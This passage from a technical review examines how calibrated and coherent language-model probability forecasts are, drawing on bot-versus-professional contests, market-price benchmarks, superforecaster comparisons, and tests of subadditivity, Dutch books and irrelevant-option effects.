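Other early models erred in a different direction. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) attribute the weak results of the models they tested to a tendency to guess that most events are unlikely. This tendency moves low forecasts away from 50%, and it can produce a decent score when most questions resolve No.

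### Bots against professional forecasters

Since 2024, Metaculus has run contests between bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site. The bots are programs that use language models, usually with a news search, to forecast without human help. They can't see the professionals' forecasts. For a question that resolves Yes, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals'. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

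| Contest | Shared questions | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 113 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals, for example 41% where the professionals gave 50%. A score of −1.25 means they typically gave it about 1% less.

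The clearest report of bots forecasting too close to 50% comes from the first contest. According to Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (2024), the professionals sometimes gave forecasts below 2% and above 90%, while the median forecast of the nine best bots stayed closer to 50%. Events that the bots gave a 29% chance happened 12% of the time.

Apart from that second figure, which looks like compression, the calibration curve points to a lean toward Yes. Events generally happened less often than the bots predicted, so the curve ran noticeably below the line of perfect calibration. Compression would put the upper end of the curve above the line. The bots' five worst results also came from forecasts between 70% and 75% on questions that resolved No. There may have been some compression too, but the lean accounts for much of the error.

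Metaculus also measured discrimination, the difference between a forecaster's average probability on questions that resolved Yes and on questions that resolved No. It was 36 percentage points for the professionals and 21 for the bots, which Metaculus takes as a sign that the bots knew less. However, compression also shrinks this difference, so discrimination is a reliable measure of knowledge only for calibrated forecasters. If the professionals had pulled every forecast toward 50% with a d of 0.21, their 36 points would have fallen to 21 with no loss of knowledge.

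In the next contest, the top bot and the professionals both appeared well calibrated, but the bot's forecasts were less extreme. The lowest fifth of its forecasts averaged 7%, against 2% for the professionals, and the highest fifth averaged 76%, against 87%. Its discrimination was 26 points, compared with 44 for the professionals. The bot most likely had less information and hedged about as much as it should have. Bad information can also make a forecast too extreme. The bot gave Nvidia a 3% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable company, while the professionals gave it 72%, because the bot's notes listed the company's value as $1.2 trillion instead of $3.6 trillion. Nvidia did not finish first, but the bot's forecast was still based on a wrong number.

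This calibration result is coarse. Each fifth held only about 20 to 25 questions, so one event or none would be unsurprising whether the true rate was 7% or 2%. The result also describes the whole bot rather than the underlying models alone. The bot's builder told the models that they had been overconfident in the past, dropped the two most extreme of eight forecasts, and averaged the other six. The models' raw answers may have been more extreme than the forecasts the bot submitted.

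All ten prize-winning bot builders who answered Metaculus' survey in early 2025 combined several forecasts. Five set a maximum and minimum for their forecasts, and only one extremized, which means moving forecasts further from 50%. A builder may cap a bot's forecasts at 95% to guard against one disastrous misreading of a question, so we can learn little about the underlying model from the cap.

The professionals' lead grew in 2025, when Metaculus added multiple-choice and numeric questions. Metaculus reports that the bots scored −9.8 on yes-or-no questions and −37.5 on multiple-choice questions in the first quarter, and −14.8 and −32.9 in the second. Much of the bots' apparent decline therefore came from the new formats. Metaculus also reports that refitting the line's constant and slope improved the bots' Brier score on yes-or-no questions from those two quarters by 0.016. The forecasts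 were therefore miscalibrated, but the size of the gain does not show in which direction.

By spring 2026 the gap between the bots and the professionals had almost closed. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) gives the bots a score of −1.25 over all 99 questions and −2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions, so neither side was clearly better. Such a small gap limits how much the bots can have been hedging. If the professionals had correctly given 98% to the likelier outcome of every question and the bots had given it 90%, the bots would have averaged about −5.

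The bots still seem to have been more cautious than the professionals. The professionals outscored them on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins, so the totals nearly balanced. A more cautious forecaster usually loses a little when the favorite comes through and gains a lot when it does not. If the professionals' extra boldness caused this pattern, it improved their total score very little. Differences in information could also have caused it, and a calibration curve for the spring forecasts would be better evidence.

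### Models that can see a market price

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared models' forecasts with prices on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A contract's price serves as the market's probability. The paper's benchmark, Prophet Arena, gave every model the same news articles and the latest prices. It covered 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, about three quarters of them in sports.

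Yang and colleagues plotted the models' probabilities against the market's for a sample of 100 events. Most models gave lower probabilities than the market, and the difference was greatest where the market's probability was close to 100 percent. Meta's Llama 4 Scout rarely gave an extreme forecast even when the market price was close to $1. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 followed the market more closely. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went above the market at prices of 50 to 60 cents but tended to stay below it at the top of the range. Yang and colleagues call this pattern conservatism.

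The plots include only contracts that resolved Yes, which can make a calibrated forecaster's probabilities look too close to 50%. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. A calibrated market gives 50 of the events a 90% probability, and 45 of them happen. It gives the other 50 a 10% probability, and 5 of them happen. A less informed model gives 50 events a 70% probability, and 35 of them happen. It gives the other 50 a 30% probability, and 15 of them happen. The model is also calibrated, and its slope is exactly 1. Yet on the 50 events that happened, the market's average probability is 82% and the model's is 58%. On the events that did not happen, the averages are 18% and 42%.

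Prophet Arena's models could see the market price, so lack of information is a weaker explanation for forecasts that stay too close to 50%. A model that is shown a price of 97 cents and answers 85% is hedging if the price is right. But plots of contracts that resolved Yes can't distinguish hedging from a general lean toward No, because both put the model below the market. Contracts that resolved No would help distinguish the two, because a hedging model should be above the market on those.

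The market price is not a perfect standard either. Yang and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping similar forecasts and averaging the gaps between the forecasts and how often the events happened. The market's error was 0.069, and the five models they highlight all had lower errors, from 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.067 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models may therefore sometimes have been right to depart from the market.

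With errors this small, the models are unlikely to be pulling forecasts strongly toward 50% across the whole range. OpenAI's o3, the best calibrated of the 23 models, often gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and was almost always right when it did. But as with the Brier score, the average error can be small even when the relative error on rare events is large.

### Parity with superforecasters

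ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its yes-or-no questions come from data series such as economic statistics, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Models have improved quickly. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 run a year later. Superforecasters led by 0.017, and the institute expected models to catch up in November 2026.

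Models seem to have matched superforecasters sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

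Equal accuracy rules out severe compression toward 50%, but not mild compression. If a calibrated forecaster pulls every answer toward 50% by the formula with d, the Brier score worsens by 4d²D. A calibrated forecaster with a Brier score of 0.085, about the superforecasters' level, has a D of 0.165. A d of 0.2 would worsen that score by 0.026, more than the superforecasters' lead in late 2025. A d of 0.05 would worsen it by less than 0.002, which would hardly affect the ranking, but it would turn a forecast of 2% into 6.8%.

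Calibration on the market half of the benchmark is also hard to interpret, because the systems can see the market's price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, a figure the Forecasting Research Institute itself had published. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the comparison, but the objection is sound, because a model that copies a calibrated price will look calibrated regardless of how it forecasts on its own.

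Such a correlation does not rule out compression. A model that turned every price p into 0.9p + 0.05 would have a correlation of exactly 1 with the market while being too close to 50% on every question. It would also score slightly worse than the price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August 11, 2026 had done worse on market questions than the price they received, and that none had reliably beaten it after correcting for the number of forecasters. Compression could explain some of those losses, but so could random errors in either direction.

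### Answers that crowd at the ends

On other kinds of questions, models err in the opposite direction. Kamath and colleagues (2026) asked 25 to 30 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each of 210 everyday inferences was, and gave the same items to eight reasoning models, which reason at length before answering. According to Jhang's summary of the results in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), people's ratings were spread across the scale, while the models rarely gave middle values and leaned toward the ends. Letting the models reason longer made no significant difference, and changing the temperature or telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person had little effect.

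Jhang's own experiments cover newer systems, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tasks are again everyday inferences. A typical one would be to judge how likely it is to have rained, given wet ground and people carrying umbrellas, and then to judge again after learning of a water festival nearby. When Jhang asked for a single number, the models often gave answers at the ends of the scale. When Jhang asked for five estimates with weights and averaged them, the share of answers at the ends fell in all 15 model setups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points.

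Part of that drop is arithmetic, because an average reaches an end of the scale only if all the estimates do. But written reasoning had a similar, smaller effect without any averaging, reducing the weight on the endpoints from 13% to 9% in one OpenAI model and from 18% to 11% in another.

Nobody can calculate a slope for these inferences because they have no recorded outcomes. A model that gives 98% where people average 75% is more extreme than people, which may or may not be an error. Evidence from factual questions fits better with overconfidence. Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence in their own answers. Most ratings fell between 80% and 100%, and they were often too high.

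The results do not contradict those from forecasting, because the tasks differ in at least two ways. An everyday inference question includes most of the relevant facts and usually seems to have one obvious answer, while informed people often disagree about forecasting questions. The procedures also differ. Metaculus's standard prompt makes the model describe one scenario that leads to No and another that leads to Yes before it gives a number, and the bot then combines five such forecasts. Both steps could pull an answer away from 0 or 100 percent.

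### Model generation, question type and search

Setting the studies side by side shows how little they have in common.

| Evidence | Models | Questions | Information supplied | Position of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and Park | GPT-4 | 23 tournament questions | Background text, sometimes the crowd's median | No significant pull to 50% |
| Halawi and colleagues | System built on models from 2023 | 914 questions from forecasting sites | News search | Worse than the crowd only where the crowd was confident |
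| Metaculus, third quarter of 2024 | Median of nine bots | 113 tournament questions | Usually news search | Closer to 50% than professionals, with a lean toward Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | One bot using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96 tournament questions | News search | Closer to 50% than professionals, but calibrated |
| Yang and colleagues | 23 models, up to GPT-5 | Kalshi contracts, mostly on sports | News and market prices | Below the market on events that happened |
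| Kamath and colleagues | Eight reasoning models | 210 everyday inferences | The question alone | Toward 0% and 100% |
| Jhang | 15 setups, up to GPT-6.1 Sol | Everyday inferences | The question alone | Toward 0% and 100% when asked for one number |

The results differ most clearly by type of question. Every sign of excessive caution in the table comes from forecasts of real events, and the crowding of probabilities near 0 and 100 percent comes from inferences about short descriptions, so a researcher who measured only one type would get the wrong idea about the other.

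The effect of model generation is less clear. Better models seem to forecast less cautiously. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, also followed confident markets the least, while GPT-5, the most accurate, stayed much closer to them. The near tie of spring 2026 fits this trend. But these comparisons don't separate a model's boldness from its knowledge, and a model that knows more should make bolder forecasts even if its slope stays the same.

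Access to search causes the same difficulty. A calibrated forecaster who loses access to the news should move toward the base rate, so cautious forecasts from a model without search are not evidence of compression. Models do not always move far enough, as the scores above 0.25 in Halawi and colleagues' study show. Yang and colleagues gave models news, prices, both or neither, and the average Brier score was best with both and worst with neither. A calibrated forecaster's score would change in the same way, so this result can't show whether the models with less information hedged too much, too little or by the right amount.

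## Do separately asked probabilities add up to more than one?

A model is subadditive if its separate answers for three or more exclusive outcomes total more than one. Most studies of models report how far such totals are from one, but not whether they are above or below it. If one model's answers for three outcomes total 1.2 and another's total 0.8, both have an absolute error of 0.2, but only the first is subadditive. Readers also can't tell whether totals are above or below one from the mean squared error of 0.22 that Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) report in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* for the partitions judged by a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, or from Yang and colleagues' score for whether a model's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes sum to one within a tolerance.

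It also matters whether the total for an event and its negation is above or below 100%. A pull toward 50% leaves this total at 100%. If it averages 110%, the model leans toward Yes, and the same lean would raise the total for three outcomes even without a pull. To tell a pull from a lean, a study therefore needs to check whether each of the two totals is above or below 100%.

### Three labels and ten questions

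Li and colleagues report both signs in *Beyond Calibration*. They used 160 short texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. Of these, 100 are pairs of sentences, labeled "entailment" if the first sentence makes the second definitely true, "contradiction" if it makes it definitely false, and "neutral" otherwise. The other 60 are medical research questions with passages from a study, labeled by whether the passages support "yes", support "no" or leave the answer uncertain.

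The researchers asked ten questions about each text, each in a separate request. For each of the three labels, one question asked whether it applied, one asked whether it did not apply, and one asked whether either of the other two applied. The tenth question asked which label applied. Every question defined all three labels and stated that exactly one applied, so a wrong total is unlikely to result from overlooked alternatives.

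Li and colleagues put the questions to two models. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, answered without written reasoning. Li and colleagues read Qwen's token probabilities for "yes" and "no" on the nine yes-or-no questions and for the option letters on the tenth. They also collected stated probabilities for the "X" and "not X" questions. Because exactly one of the three labels applies, coherent answers must average one third across the labels for "X" and two thirds for each of the other two forms.

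| Question or total | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen, token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| The label is either Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | |
| Total for X and not X | 1 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Total for the three labels | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to more than one for 159 of the 160 texts, a pattern called subadditivity. Repeating a request changed Jev's answer by only about 0.01 on average, so random variation can't explain the excess. Qwen's token probabilities added up to less than one for 132 texts, the reverse of the human pattern.

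The total of 1.03 for Qwen's stated probabilities is calculated from its average for a single label, and the uncertainty in that average allows anything from about 0.97 to 1.08. The total also differed between tasks. By the same calculation, it was about 0.91 for the sentence pairs and 1.22 for the medical texts, so the same model with the same readout gave totals both below and above one.

Qwen's probabilities for a statement and its negation also tend to add up to less than one when read from its token probabilities, and to more than one when Qwen states them. By its token probabilities, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. It gave "the label is entailment" an average of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" an average of 0.42, which add up to 0.53. In its stated probabilities, it answered "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10. The average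 absolute errors, 0.29 for the token probabilities and 0.12 for the stated ones, don't show this difference in direction.

"Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event, but only the second names its parts. Support theory predicts that the version with named parts will get the same probability or a higher one. Both systems gave it a lower one, by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen's token probabilities, which is the opposite of the unpacking effect. Li and colleagues had no control for rewording, so the drop may reflect how the systems handle "either ... or" rather than the naming of parts.

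Whether Qwen's token probabilities count as subadditive for a pair of labels depends on how the pair is worded. The probabilities of two labels judged separately add up to 0.476 on average, which is more than the 0.435 for "either Y or Z" but less than the 0.498 for "not X".

### Separating a pull from a lean

Li and colleagues did not fit the formula p′ = (1 − 2d)p + d to their data, but the averages in the table are enough to test it. The formula predicts an average of 1/3 + d/3 for a single label, so Jev's 0.380 implies a d of about 0.14. With that d, the formula predicts 2/3 − d/3, or 0.62, for the complement of a label. Jev's average for "either Y or Z" was 0.624, almost exactly as predicted, but its average for "not X" was 0.674. No value of d can fit both averages, because the formula gives the same probability for any two descriptions of the same event.

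We can do a little better by adding a lean, a constant e that raises every answer if the model favors Yes and lowers it if the model favors No. The averages for "X" and "not X" are then

1/3 + d/3 + e and 2/3 − d/3 + e.

An event and its negation total 1 + 2e, and the three labels total 1 + d + 3e. Solving for the two unknowns gives these rough values:

| System | Pull toward 50% (d) | Lean toward Yes (e) |
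|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | −0.06 | 0.03 |

On these figures, more than half of Jev's excess of 0.14 comes from a lean toward Yes, which is counted once for each of the three labels, and the rest comes from a pull toward 50%. Qwen's token probabilities have a stronger pull toward 50% than Jev's, but a large lean toward No outweighs its effect on the total. Without that lean, the three labels would total 1.11 instead of 0.71. Qwen's stated probabilities have a negative d, so they lie slightly too far from 50%. This is consistent with about 70% of them being either 0.05 or 0.95.

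Two unknowns can always fit two averages, so only the "either Y or Z" question tests this model. The model fails that test, predicting averages of 0.674 for Jev and 0.498 for Qwen's token probabilities when the actual averages were 0.624 and 0.435. Jev's lean also isn't constant, since its answers to "X" and "not X" totaled 1.13 where it was least certain about X and 1.01 where it was most certain. The fitted values are still good enough to show that a total above one is weak evidence of compression and a total below one is weak evidence against it.

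Scaling the yes-or-no probabilities to sum to one also does not make them match the answers to the "which label applies" question. Jev's probabilities for the same label under the two kinds of question differed by 0.091 on average. Dividing the three yes-or-no probabilities by their total left an average difference of 0.096.

All of these questions are classification tasks, in which the model is given the text that settles the answer. Jev's 1.14 may not apply to questions about next month's interest rates, for which the evidence is incomplete and scattered across many sources.

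### What a token probability measures

In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) found a large error in the opposite direction in a token readout. They wrote 1,000 small problems with exact answers. One problem gives the number of objects of each of four kinds (67, 85, 9 and 79) and the chance that each kind would produce the observed evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the evidence came from one of the first two kinds is 220/317, or 69%. Jev gave 84% when asked a yes-or-no question and 97% when the same two possibilities appeared as a choice.

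They also tested Kev, an open model with an added component that assigns probabilities to the listed options, and the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. For the Qwen models, they used token probabilities. The total for an event and its negation differed from one by an average of 0.09 for Jev, 0.12 for the base Qwen model, 0.51 for Kev and 0.80 for the post-trained Qwen model.

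These are absolute errors, which don't show direction, but Chen and Li later found that every pair from Kev and the post-trained model totaled more than one. The average total was therefore 1.51 for Kev and 1.80 for the post-trained model, the latter equivalent to giving an event and its negation about 90% each.

A pull toward 50% can't produce such totals. Part of the error comes from the symbols that stand for the answers. When Chen and Li swapped the displayed order of "no" and "yes" along with their identifiers, the post-trained model's error fell from 0.80 to 0.44. A model may favor one symbol over another whatever the question is, and that preference becomes part of the probability read from its tokens. This may also be why two Qwen models, both read through their token probabilities, have average totals of 0.74 and 1.80.

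Token probabilities agree better with stated probabilities when the tokens are numbers. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested six models from 2024 on 400 uncertain claims, each paired with its negation, and a seventh, GPT-4o, on 100. For two OpenAI models, they also averaged the numbers each model was most likely to write, weighted by their token probabilities. With this method, the two probabilities in a pair missed a sum of 100% by more than 10 percentage points in 55% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, compared with 53% when the model simply stated its probabilities. The average for stated probabilities across all seven models was 72%. Freedman and Toni don't report whether the sums were above or below 100%, so the models may have leaned toward Yes, toward No, or toward each on different claims.

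### Bets that a model must lose

Stated probabilities for future events are closer to what a forecaster would use. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested these probabilities with forecasts of share prices.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. For example, someone could charge the invented central bank forecaster a total of $1.09 for four tickets, one on each outcome, that each pay $1 if their outcome happens. The profit is 9 cents on stakes of $4, or 2.25 cents per dollar staked. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists.

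Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee:

profit = max over b of [min over ω of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢ(ω) − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the stake on that event, negative for a bet against it. Mᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens under outcome ω and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize the worst-case profit. This profit also equals the smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. In the central bank example, lowering each of the four answers by 2.25 percentage points would bring the total to 100%.

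The researchers picked 100 combinations of a stock and a date from late 2025. They gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and divided the next day's return into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. Four ranges can form 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. Each model estimated the probability of each event in a separate session.

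The test covered fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their average profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means that at least one answer in a set would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

More coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the relevant dates, which could have improved their accuracy but would not by itself make their answers incoherent. The link between accuracy and coherence does not hold in some other tests. In Chen and Li's problems, Kev's answers were closer on average than Jev's to the exact probabilities when the question listed every category, but its violations of complementarity were more than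 five times as large.

The profit doesn't show whether the probabilities of the parts add up to more or less than the probability of the whole, because a bettor can exploit either error. In Andrews and Sarkar's worked example, they add up to less, which is the reverse of subadditivity. The model gave 0.4000 to a small fall and 0.3833 to a small rise, for a total of 0.7833, but it gave 0.8167 to a return in either range. The bettor therefore buys the two parts and sells the whole.

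The three probabilities are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. Since the model had 60 past returns to work from, it probably counted the returns in each range and miscounted at least once. Two of Andrews and Sarkar's variations fit this explanation. Incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B fell when the prompt supplied the counts and rose sharply when the prompt told the model to count the returns itself.

Costello and Watts's noise theory also starts from miscounting, but it predicts that the parts will exceed the whole on average. One example, chosen because it was particularly incoherent, can't test that prediction. Andrews and Sarkar report only the profits, but the full set of answers could test it. The four ranges form a partition, and all 15 models judged each range separately, so each model's average total would show whether it is subadditive.

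In their other variations, adding an irrelevant remark such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and some such remarks increased the profit about tenfold. The average profit was also more than three times as high when the forecast was for a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead than when it was for the next day's return. Across five runs, 95% of the answers were identical, so random variation between answers was not the main cause.

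### Consistency checks on forecasting questions

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) applied ten checks to questions taken from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold or generated from news articles. A model wrote logically related versions of each question, such as its negation or its combination with a second question, and the forecasters answered every version separately.

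Their main measure is also a guaranteed betting profit, but against a market maker whose prices move as people trade. If a model gives p to an event and q to its negation, the profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p and q add up to one. Answers of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failure. Answers of 50% and 40% give the same value, so the measure doesn't show whether the total is above or below one. A 10-point error gives a larger value when the answers are near the ends of the scale. For example, answers of 89% and 1% give about 0.057, nearly six times as much.

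OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles. It failed about as often when the second question only reworded the first, on 56% and 53% of pairs. Much of its apparent trouble with negation may therefore be a general sensitivity to wording.

Two of the other checks use sums that Costello and Watts tested on people, and they help distinguish a pull toward 50% from scatter in both directions. The first rule is that P(A) + P(B and not A) equals P(A or B), and the second is that P(A) + P(B) equals P(A or B) + P(A and B). A constant pull makes the left side of the first equation too large but keeps the two sides of the second equal. If such a pull were the main problem, o1-mini should have failed the first rule much more often than the second. It failed the first on 60% and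 63% of question sets and the second on 65% and 57%. A pull may still be present, but scatter must account for many of the failures.

Paleka and colleagues found a weaker link between coherence and accuracy than Andrews and Sarkar did, and the link varied by check. On questions from forecasting sites, the correlation across forecasters between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities and 0.60 for the negation check. On the news questions, the correlation for the negation check was −0.36, meaning that forecasters that violated this check more tended to be more accurate.

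In a newer study, *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models about related events in separate chats, using questions from ForecastBench. They include a few individual answers, which show whether the probabilities add up to more or less than 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, for a total of 123%. Someone who asked only the negative question would infer a 12% chance of a blockade or quarantine, about a third of the direct answer. Gemma 4 31B gave 15% and 80%, for a total of 95%, and Qwen2.5-32B gave 20% and 90%, for a total of 110%.

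Filbry and colleagues' examples include five complement pairs, of which four add up to more than 100% and one adds up to less. They chose these examples to illustrate violations, so the examples can't show what such pairs add up to on average.

Some of their examples break an even simpler rule, called nesting, under which a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas region at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. Freedman and Toni found the same problem in older models, which gave the narrower of two claims a strictly lower probability only 58% of the time. Neither a pull toward 50% nor a constant bias in one direction can reverse the order of two probabilities, so these errors must have another source.

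### When the model can see its earlier answers

Filbry and colleagues counted any violation of a rule, however small. When they asked related questions in separate chats, models broke a given rule in more than half of the scenarios in almost every case. When one chat contained all the related questions, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma. Andrews and Sarkar almost eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence by putting all 14 events in one prompt. Jev's violations of complementarity, however, did not shrink when Li and colleagues sent it all ten questions in one request.

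This makes the most impressive result for any model harder to interpret. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states. In a separate session for each person, the researchers gave GPT-5 that person's age, sex, education and home state and asked it the same 78 questions. They told it to give its first impressions and to answer as if it did not know who had won.

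Biden winning a state counted as the event, and Trump winning it counted as the event's negation. Two states have four possible outcomes, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri.

| Average absolute error | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and negation | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Four outcomes for two states | 1.250 | 0.00108 |

The human errors don't show whether the totals were above or below one, but the second error, an average of 1.25, almost certainly comes mainly from totals above one. A total can fall short of one by at most one, and only if a person answers 0% to all four questions. If nearly all the errors came from totals above one, the average total was about 2.25. A pull toward 50% can't fully explain that, because someone who answers 50% to every question reaches a total of only 2. These people must also have leaned toward saying that combinations of results were likely.

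GPT-5's totals were almost exactly one, so it showed no subadditivity. However, it could see its seven most recent answers. The session began with six questions about single states, so when GPT-5 had judged one candidate's chances in Ohio, that answer was still visible when it judged the other's. It could satisfy complementarity by subtracting the first answer from 100. Each pair of states later brought about two dozen questions, too many for all the earlier answers to stay visible, so visible answers may not fully explain the four-outcome result.

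On average, GPT-5 gave Trump a better chance than Biden of winning Georgia, which Biden won, so it was not simply reproducing the election result. It also broke other rules of probability. In 18.8% of its judgments of combined events, it rated the combination more probable than one of the two events in it. People did this in 58.5% of their judgments.

Yuan and colleagues' forecaster, which uses GPT-5.1 but answers each question independently after a separate news search, gave very different results. If its squared error of 0.22 measures the gap between a partition's total probability and one, the typical gap was nearly 0.5. The questions also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing earlier answers.

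### Totals with a known direction

The table gives the average total of the probabilities for separately worded questions. The correct total is one. A cell is blank if the study did not test that number of outcomes or reported only absolute errors, failure rates or isolated examples. GPT-5's errors are so small that its totals round to one whether they are slightly too high or too low.

No study in the table reports whether the probabilities of three or more outcomes of a future event add up to more or less than one. The nearest evidence is Zhu and Griffiths' test of models from 2023. The models gave two mutually exclusive parts of an event a higher total probability than the event itself, but the test did not include a full set of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to one.

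| Study | Model and readout | Event and negation | Three outcomes | Four outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Jev, returned probability | 1.05 | 1.14 | |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, token | 0.74 | 0.71 | |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 1.05 | 1.03 | |
| Chen and Li | Jev, returned probability | | | |
| Chen and Li | Kev, returned probability | 1.51 | | |
| Chen and Li | Qwen3.5-4B base, token | | | |
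| Chen and Li | Qwen3.5-4B post-trained, token | 1.80 | | |
| Imannezhad and colleagues | GPT-5, stated, with recent answers visible | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Andrews and Sarkar | 15 models, stated | | | |
| Paleka and colleagues | o1-mini, stated | | | |
| Freedman and Toni | Seven models from 2024, stated | | | |
| Filbry and colleagues | Three models, stated, separate chats | | | |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.1 with news search | | | |

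## Does listing more possibilities or steps change a model's forecast?

When a forecaster divides 100% among listed options, an error shows only when someone changes the list. Adding a clearly irrelevant option should barely change the other probabilities. Adding a duplicate of an existing option should take part of that option's probability and leave the others unchanged.

### One more option

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested both expectations in October 2026 on Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, materials and analysis before collecting the data.

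The test used 2,500 short texts, mostly customer requests to be sorted by purpose. For each text, Jev first divided 100% between the correct label and the strongest wrong one. The researchers then added a third option and measured how much the odds between the first two labels changed. For this they used the 647 texts for which Jev had given both labels at least 5% when choosing from the full set of labels. They also repeated each measurement and subtracted the random variation between identical requests to Jev.

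| Added option | Typical size of the shift, in log-odds | Average shift toward the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.20 to 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26 to 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24 to 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43 to 0.52 | 0.36 |

Even adding an unrelated topic moved the odds, although its own probability was at most 0.1%. A shift of 0.3 in the log odds turns a probability of 70% into 63% or 76%. Jev's first choice was more stable. On the banking texts, it changed in 5% to 6% of cases when an option was added, or 15% when the added option was a paraphrase.

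Before a paraphrase of the wrong label was added, the correct label averaged 65.6% and the wrong one 34.4%. Afterward, the correct label averaged 64.0%, the original wording of the wrong label 23.6%, and the paraphrase 12.4%. The wrong answer's total therefore rose by less than two percentage points, although the probability of its original wording alone fell by almost a third. If Jev had scored each option separately and scaled the scores to total 100%, the duplicate would have cut the correct label to about 49%.

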